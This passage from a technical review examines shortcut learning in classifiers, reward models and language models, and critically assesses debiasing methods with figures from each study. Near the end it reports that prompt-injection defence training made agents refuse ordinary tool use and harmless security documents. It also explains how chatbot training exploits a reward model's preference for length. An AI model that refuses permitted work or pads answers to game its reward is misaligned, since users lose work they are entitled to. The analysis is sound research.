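| Work | Models | Data in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Linear models, image networks | Numbers, digits, photographs |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Small networks, image networks | Points, digits, photographs |
| Shah and colleagues | Small networks, image networks | Numbers, joined pictures |
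| Hermann and colleagues | Small networks, one image network | Numbers, shapes, photographs |
| Puli and colleagues | Linear models, neural networks | Numbers, photographs, online comments |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer networks | Strings of signs |
| Chou and Hoang | One- and two-layer transformers | Lists of five numbers |

On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, Puli and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 to 10 points by discouraging very high scores, an improvement their account predicts. But a method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples did equally well, so the gain does not show that their explanation is the right one.

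Language models learn simple patterns first. *Position* cites work from 2025 in which models' early predictions followed the frequency of single words, and soon afterwards a part of the network formed that predicts each word from the one before. The models kept learning beyond this point. One plausible reason is that word frequencies predict text badly, so the loss remains high and training keeps changing the model. In fine-tuning with two or three labels, by contrast, a single cue can bring the loss on most examples close to zero. Du and colleagues cite reading-comprehension models that picked up a shortcut in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

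Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested a related idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the text. Theirs learned the probability of the text given the label, then picked the label that made the text most probable. Because it had to predict every word, it could not stop learning once it had found a cue. On CivilComments, with both kinds of model trained from scratch, its worst-group accuracy was higher than the ordinary classifier's (61.4% against 53.3%), but its accuracy on ordinary test data was lower (79.8% against 90.6%).

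The objective does not protect against all shortcuts, either. Kasa and colleagues' version of GPT-2 classified in the same way and scored almost zero in its worst group when the cue was Shakespearean style. A model that has to account for every word will give great weight to a cue like style, which affects all of them.

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds less to our understanding of language models than its title suggests. It trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on artificial tasks such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. After ordinary training, the model scored 19.4% on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. But 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut rule and only 30% the true one, so the model may simply have learned the rule that most of its data followed.

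*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the idea of gradient starvation to chatbots, arguing that common phrases dominate training before the model learns the rare words that carry the meaning. It also says that easy words have much larger gradients than hard ones. That may be true of their combined gradient, because easy words are so numerous, but under the logistic loss, any single word the model already predicts well has a smaller gradient than a hard one. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports theoretical results that confirm simplicity bias in transformers, and notes that the loss can be low even when the model has found only the easiest feature of an example.

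The evidence for these mechanisms is therefore strongest in fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT. The mechanisms make shortcuts likely in the post-training of large models too, but no one has yet directly measured gradient starvation or feature availability in those models.

### Reward models

The two-feature example carries over almost unchanged to reward models. If r(A) is such a model's score for the answer that a person preferred and r(B) its score for the rejected one, the usual loss is

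ln(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic loss again, with the difference between the two rewards as the signed score. The core feature is now the difference in quality, and the cue might be the difference in length. If people mostly prefer longer answers because those answers are more thorough, both features fit the data, but length is far easier to detect than quality.

Suppose the reward model ends up with the weights from the example, 0.1 for quality and 0.3 for length. The developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If an answer becomes one unit longer and two units worse in quality, its reward rises by 0.3 for length and falls by 0.2 for quality, so training reinforces the change. Training would also reinforce headings, bullet points or a confident tone if the reward model favoured those.

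A shortcut in a reward model is worse than one in an ordinary classifier. A classifier that rates beer reviews by tone fails when a negative review happens to be cheerful. A chatbot in training generates many answers, and whatever raises the reward becomes more common, including padding. Length correlated with quality in the answers that people compared, but training on the reward model produces long answers that are no better, which breaks the correlation the reward model depends on.

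Recent evidence supports each step of this account. Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that leading reward models still had problems with length. Helff and colleagues used train puzzles to show that a model can learn a shortcut because of its checker alone. Their checker was a program, not a learned model, so the experiment does not show how much of a learned preference for length ends up in today's chatbots. That preference may be fading in some graders, since Queen and Zou found it had weakened in language models used as judges.

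Some methods train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, DPO and KTO, along with ordinary fine-tuning on model answers. It used tasks in mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from documents, and compared data with 10% and 90% spurious correlation. Performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%, and no method was best in every case. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not remove the problem, because the correlation is in the preferences.

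Preference data also bring back the identification problem. When a rater mistakes a convincing wrong answer for a correct one, the wrong answer is labelled as better. Developers therefore cannot use these labels to separate answers that are better from answers that only look better to the rater, however many pairs they collect and however varied the topics. A reward model that learns what convinces raters will fit such data slightly better than one that learns what is correct. To separate the two, developers need labels that do not depend on the rater's impression, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof.

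## Methods for removing shortcuts and their limits

When a cue and the core feature always agree in the training data, a model cannot learn from that data which one to use. A method for removing shortcuts therefore has to add information, or at least an assumption about how models behave when they use a shortcut. The table sorts the main methods by what a developer has to supply.

| What the developer supplies | Method |
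|---|---|
| The cue, marked on every training example | Balanced data, Group DRO |
| The cue, marked on a small separate set | Deep feature reweighting |
| An assumption that a first model's errors reveal the exceptions | JTT, AFR |
| An assumption that a short part of the text justifies the label | A2R, CR |
| Data from several sources | Invariant risk minimisation |
| A different training objective | Generative classifiers |
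| A set of examples free of the shortcut | Gradient-aware reweighting |
| A label for the subject of each text | CURE |

### Balancing the data

A developer who knows the cue can make it uninformative, for instance by discarding reviews until casual tone is equally common with both labels. This can remove most of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) sorted 206,175 MNLI training pairs into six groups by their label and whether they contained a negative word such as "never". The smallest group, entailments with a negative word, had 1,521 pairs. Cutting every group to that size would leave 9,126 pairs, about 4% of the data. Giving the rare pairs extra weight keeps all the data, but each pair in the smallest group would then count about 23 times as much as an average one, and a large model may memorise them.

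The alternative is to write new examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. This worked well for BERT on HANS, where the researchers knew the cue and could generate pairs from templates. For less mechanical cues, a language model can do the rewriting, but this takes longer. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method, RAZOR, took over 600 milliseconds of training time per example, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning. RAZOR also didn't improve RoBERTa's score on film reviews where the cue was the subject under discussion, probably because it targets individual words and not subjects. RoBERTa scored 78.7% on balanced test data with RAZOR and 78.8% without it.

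Balancing removes only the correlations the developer has described, which may be why models stayed biased in Serrano and colleagues' experiment with single words.

### Group DRO: training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 0.7% of the data, like the 1,521 entailments, has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

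minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where θ is the model's weights, n_g is the size of group g, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the examples in the group. Suppose 95% of the examples follow the shortcut. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on those and 2.0 on the exceptions, while model B has 0.3 and 0.4. Ordinary training prefers A, whose average is 0.195 against 0.305. Group DRO prefers B, whose worst loss is 0.4 against 2.0. Its objective also covers test data with any other mixture of the same groups, because the average loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss of the worst group in it.

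Group DRO fails if the model can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI until its accuracy was about 99% on even the worst training group. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so minimising the worst group's loss was almost the same as minimising the average loss. On test data, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO. When the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted all the data, the figures were 66.0% and 77.7%. Average accuracy was then slightly lower with Group DRO (81.4%) than with ordinary training (82.8%).

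A strong penalty on large weights had a similar benefit for photographs but did not help BERT. The method also protects only the groups the developer has defined, so a model trained with groups based on negative words can still use word overlap as much as before.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on a cue may have learned the core feature too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the cue. They trained networks on data with different degrees of correlation between bird type and background, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on versions with a plain grey background.

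| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary photographs | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds well once the background was removed. It had learned about birds, perhaps partly in earlier training on other photographs, but gave the background too much weight.

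The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature extracted by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only this layer, on a small set in which every combination of cue and label is equally common, which takes minutes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the method works better with held-out examples than with reused training examples, possibly because the network has already memorised the exceptions to the shortcut in its training data.

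*UNMASK* found that the method also helped with text, in its case toxic comments. Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 that carried a planted name's effect, a related repair because it also leaves most of the trained model unchanged.

But no reweighting can recover a feature that the network has not kept. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture shows a simple digit above a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, retraining on the last layer's features could not recover the vehicle well. Retraining worked better when 1% of the training pictures were exceptions, or when the lower picture was easier to recognise. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last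 layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Learning from a first model's errors

When the cue is unknown, a model's mistakes may help identify it. For example, a model that has learned the tone rule for beer reviews misclassifies cheerful critics and grumpy casual drinkers. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a model briefly, finds the training examples on which its loss is high, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated. AFR, one of the methods in the Shortcut Maze study, uses the same idea but retrains only the last layer.

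Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reviews are exceptions to the tone rule and the first model gets exactly those wrong. If each exception appears nine times in the new training set, tone agrees with the label in 900 examples and disagrees in 900, so it no longer helps predict the label. Now suppose that 50 of the other reviews have the wrong label. The first model's predictions don't match those labels either, so these reviews also appear nine times. Wrong labels then make up about a fifth of the new training set, compared with a twentieth of the old one.

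The developer must also decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind chose such settings with a validation set rich in exceptions, which again requires knowing the cue. Li and colleagues instead chose JTT's settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data. On toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% with ordinary training to 55.6% with JTT. On photographs of celebrities it fell from 50.5% to 42.1%, and on tissue slides from a new hospital, JTT's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

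### Selecting the evidence first

A2R and CR each use a selector and a predictor. The selector picks out some of the text, and the predictor chooses the label using only that selection. If the selector leaves out the cue, the predictor can't use it.

A2R works only if its selector can separate the cue from the evidence. In the Shortcut Maze, it could drop the sentence that named a place without losing any opinion, but every sentence that contains an opinion also shows the author's style. The word "honestly" is harder to drop than a place name because it appears in the same sentence as part of the review.

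Selection alone also does not train the model to ignore a cue. Training rewards a selector for picking text that helps predict the label, and at λ = 1 the sentence about the place does help. A selector that can pick only a few sentences will leave that sentence out if the opinions are more informative, but it could pick a stronger cue first.

### Comparing several environments

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs data from several sources, called environments, but no description of the cue. It looks for features Φ on which a single rule w is the best possible rule in every environment at once:

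w minimises Rᵉ(v, Φ) over all rules v, for every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Suppose that 90% of casual reviews in one magazine are positive, but only 70% in another. The best rule based on tone would predict "positive" with 90% confidence for the first magazine and 70% for the second, so no single rule is best for both. If the reviewers' verdicts mean the same thing in both magazines, a rule based on verdicts can pass the test.

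The main objection is that the shortcut's link to the label has to differ between environments. If casual reviews are 90% positive in both magazines, the tone rule passes too. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods of this type for relying on strong assumptions and needing predefined environments. There may also be too few environments. A related calibration result for linear models, by Wald and colleagues, requires more than two environments for each spurious feature, but a text dataset may have dozens of such features and only a few sources.

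IRM also had low accuracy in at least one recent comparison, though it improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on three artificial reasoning tasks, using examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. IRM scored 34.4%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 36.0% for Group DRO.

### Generative classifiers

A *generative classifier* like the one Li and colleagues trained puts each possible label y in front of a text x in turn. It chooses the label with the largest P(x | y) × P(y), where P(x | y) is the probability of the text given that label.

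Li and colleagues used the toxic comments to test whether a generative classifier keeps learning after it has found a shortcut. In the ordinary classifier, comments that fitted the shortcut soon had almost no influence on training, but in the generative one their influence did not fade. They also trained the same network with three objectives, so the network's design cannot explain the difference.

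| What the network learns to predict | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Generative classifiers also had the best accuracy under distribution shift on the study's other four benchmarks, but all four consist of images.

Kasa and colleagues at Amazon revisited the question for text in 2026. In their experiment with Shakespearean film reviews, the generative GPT-2 scored almost zero in its worst group. They also compared the worst-group accuracies of classifiers of several sizes on the same collection of toxic comments.

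| Size | BERT | GPT-2, text given label | GPT-2, text then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million weights | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| 30.3 million | 43.3% | 27.1% | 52.9% |
| 120.4 million | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |
| Pretrained | 44.8% | 32.8% | 40.6% |

The generative classifier was worse than BERT at every size. The smallest one's overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 of 0.833 are what a program would get by calling every comment harmless, if 88.6% of them are. It had probably learned nothing useful, so its score of zero is not evidence of a shortcut. Such a failure would fit *Generative or Discriminative?*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which found that very small generative classifiers hardly improved with more data.

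The same figure casts doubt on the result of Li and colleagues. Their generative classifier was right on 79.8% of comments, about nine points less than a program that labels every comment harmless, so it must have labelled many harmless comments toxic. Such a classifier will catch more toxic comments in every identity group, whether or not it relies on identity terms. If the ordinary classifier's worst group was a toxic one, as is likely when toxic comments are rare, part of the gain from 35.7% to 61.4% may come from labelling more comments toxic overall. Comparing the classifiers when both label the same share of comments toxic would show how much.

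Both teams also experimented with artificial data, and their results again disagree. Li and colleagues combined a core feature with a cue that was right 90% of the time and 1,024 random numbers. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, gave the cue almost no weight after 16 examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. But when they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data.

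Kasa and colleagues objected that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage on data that matches its assumptions. They compared two neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 weights), and the ordinary network was consistently more accurate than the generative one, both overall and in the worst group. However, their main set-up has only two random numbers, so an ordinary classifier has little it can use to memorise exceptions. In further runs with up to 64 random numbers, the generative network's accuracy fell to near that of guessing.

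The Shakespeare experiment is the strongest evidence for text. A generative classifier should fail on it because the probability of a text is a product over its words. If a review has 20 words and the style makes each of them 1.5 times as probable under "negative", the style favours "negative" by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which would outweigh a verdict that favours "positive" by 100 to 1. The effect of a single cue word doesn't multiply in this way, so generative classifiers may still help with such cues.

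The evidence is mixed on whether a model that predicts the text first and the label last is a good compromise. It beat BERT in only two of the four rows above, and Li and colleagues found no gain from it.

### Two recent methods for language models

Cao and colleagues' method, from March 2026, looks at the gradient of each training example, the direction in which that example pushes the model's weights. It compares this with the average push from a validation set. Let A be the cosine between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. Let R be the share of the push that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it. The example's score and weight are

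S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5) and w = e^(−3S).

An example with A = −0.2 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.7 and a weight of about 0.12, so it counts about an eighth as much as an example with a score of zero. A second step removes part of the influence of suspicious examples.

With both steps, accuracy on examples where the shortcut misleads rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. The next best method scored 54.6%. However, all 500 validation examples followed the true rule, while most of the 2,000 training examples followed the shortcut rule. The method thus had many clean examples, and the eleven methods compared did not include simply training on them. A separate table gives 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings.

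For any example with A below 0.3, the second step deletes the part of the push that lies along the validation push. This makes sense when A is negative, but it is puzzling when A is between 0 and 0.3, because the deleted part would have helped.

CURE, the method of Kocak and colleagues, aims at a cue that word lists can't capture, the subject of a review. It works on the internal representation that a pretrained model computes for each text:

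1. GPT-4o labels each training review with a subject or other concept, such as "food" or "humour".
2. A small classifier learns to recognise the concept from the representation.
3. A filter learns to change the representation until that classifier can only guess. Another network tries to rebuild the original from the filtered version, and the filter is penalised if it can't.
4. A further network brings each review's representation close to its filtered version, and the sentiment classifier learns from the result.

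RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews with balanced concepts, and from 89.3% to 91.5% on Yelp. These gains are modest, and judging from the published percentages, the test sets seem to have had only about 600 and 400 reviews. The Yelp gain would then be nine reviews. Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but it relies on GPT-4o to label the concepts.

The two goals in the third step also conflict. If a network could rebuild the original representation perfectly from the filtered version, the filtered version would still contain the concept, since the first classifier could read it from the rebuilt one. The filter can make the concept hard for one particular classifier to detect without removing it.

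### Correcting answers after training

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tried to correct a model's answers without retraining it or knowing the cue. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender should not matter. Changing a single gender word altered 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease.

The method checks whether the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer. If the preference grows from an early layer to the last, the method strengthens it. If an early "yes" fails to grow, the method shifts the answer towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its right answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

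More than a third of the hypertension answers therefore still depended on a word that should not matter. Some of the improvement in accuracy may also be unrelated to gender. The method can overrule a weak "yes" but never a weak "no", so it would help any model that answers "yes" too often.

### Why suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Adding a second cue to the two-feature example used earlier to explain the preference for cues shows a further problem. The core feature equals y, cue A equals 3y and cue B equals 2y. The table gives each feature's contribution to the score of the maximum-margin rule, before and after a developer balances the data for cue A.

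| | Core feature | Cue A | Cue B | Score if A flips | Score if B flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Balanced for A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.60 |

A positive score means the answer is correct. Before the change, the rule gives wrong answers when cue A is misleading but correct answers when cue B is. After the change, A no longer affects the rule's answers, but they are wrong when B is misleading. If a developer tests only for reliance on A, the change will seem to have worked completely.

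"Whac-A-Mole", a 2023 study of image models by Li and others, found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Zhao and colleagues, who cite that result, trained image models on photographs in which the background, a watermark or both correlated with the label. Models trained with both cues did better on shifted data than models trained with only the background cue, but worse than models trained with only the watermark cue. The watermark had apparently made the models rely less on the background, so removing it could increase that reliance again.

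MiMu is meant to reduce all shortcuts at once. It trains one copy of a transformer with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second copy learns from the first while random parts of its attention are hidden, to keep it from depending on any one place in the input. On HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. The researchers also trained BERT on Quora question pairs and tested it on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

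| Method | Duplicates | Non-duplicates | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.2% | 23.2% | 54.2% |
| MiMu | 69.8% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Reweighting for word overlap | 89.2% | 50.6% | 69.9% |

MiMu more than doubled accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails, but accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut works fell by about half as much as that gain. The older method in the last row, which was given word overlap as the cue, did better, so knowing the cue evidently still helps a good deal.

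### Lost signal and biased validation data

Removing a cue can also remove useful information. Without the network that checks what the filter has lost, CURE's accuracy with RoBERTa on Yelp fell from 91.5% to 79.8%, below the 89.3% of ordinary fine-tuning. Even a filter that removed only the concept would sometimes lower accuracy. Kocak and colleagues found that most film reviews labelled as humorous were positive, and ignoring humour makes a model less accurate if that also holds where it will be used. They therefore included an option that strengthens the link instead.

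It is also hard to tell whether a method has worked, because ordinary validation data contain the same correlation as the training data. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, while group DRO with early stopping gave 93.2% and 86.0%. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the ordinarily trained model, which relies on the background.

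Many of the successes above depended on validation or retraining data without this bias. Collecting such data requires knowing the cue, or at least a setting where it does not hold. If nobody has noticed the cue, a developer has no obvious way to tell whether an accurate model is also robust.

### Safety training that adds shortcuts

Safety training can introduce new shortcuts. Agents that read web pages, emails or files may come across text written to give them new instructions. Developers train models to ignore such text, using examples of attacks and of harmless requests. If the attacks share a vocabulary or format, a model can learn to react to those features rather than to the attempt to take control.

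In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested several models with this kind of training on 97 ordinary agent tasks, such as finding a report in a folder. Models without this training produced a valid first action about 97% of the time. With two of the three defences, that rate fell to between 23% and 54%, because the agents refused to use their tools or produced commands that the software could not read. In the worst case, the share of tasks completed fell from 50.5% to 1.0%.

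Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcut learning. The best support for this is a separate test on harmless technical documents that used security vocabulary. The untrained models refused none of them, while models with the same two defences refused 25% to 71%.

The explanation fits the failed first actions less well. At that point the agent had read only its instructions and the task, so it could not have been reacting to a suspicious phrase in a document. The defence training may instead have weakened the model's ability to use tools, for example if the training examples contained few tool calls. A failed first step did not always prevent success, since one model failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them.

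The third defence did almost no damage. An agent trained with it completed 85.6% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% for the untrained model, and hardly ever refused harmless documents. The agent was built on a slightly newer model than the one it was compared with, which may have hidden a small loss. Even so, the result suggests that the damage comes from how developers train the model and is not an unavoidable consequence of resisting attacks.
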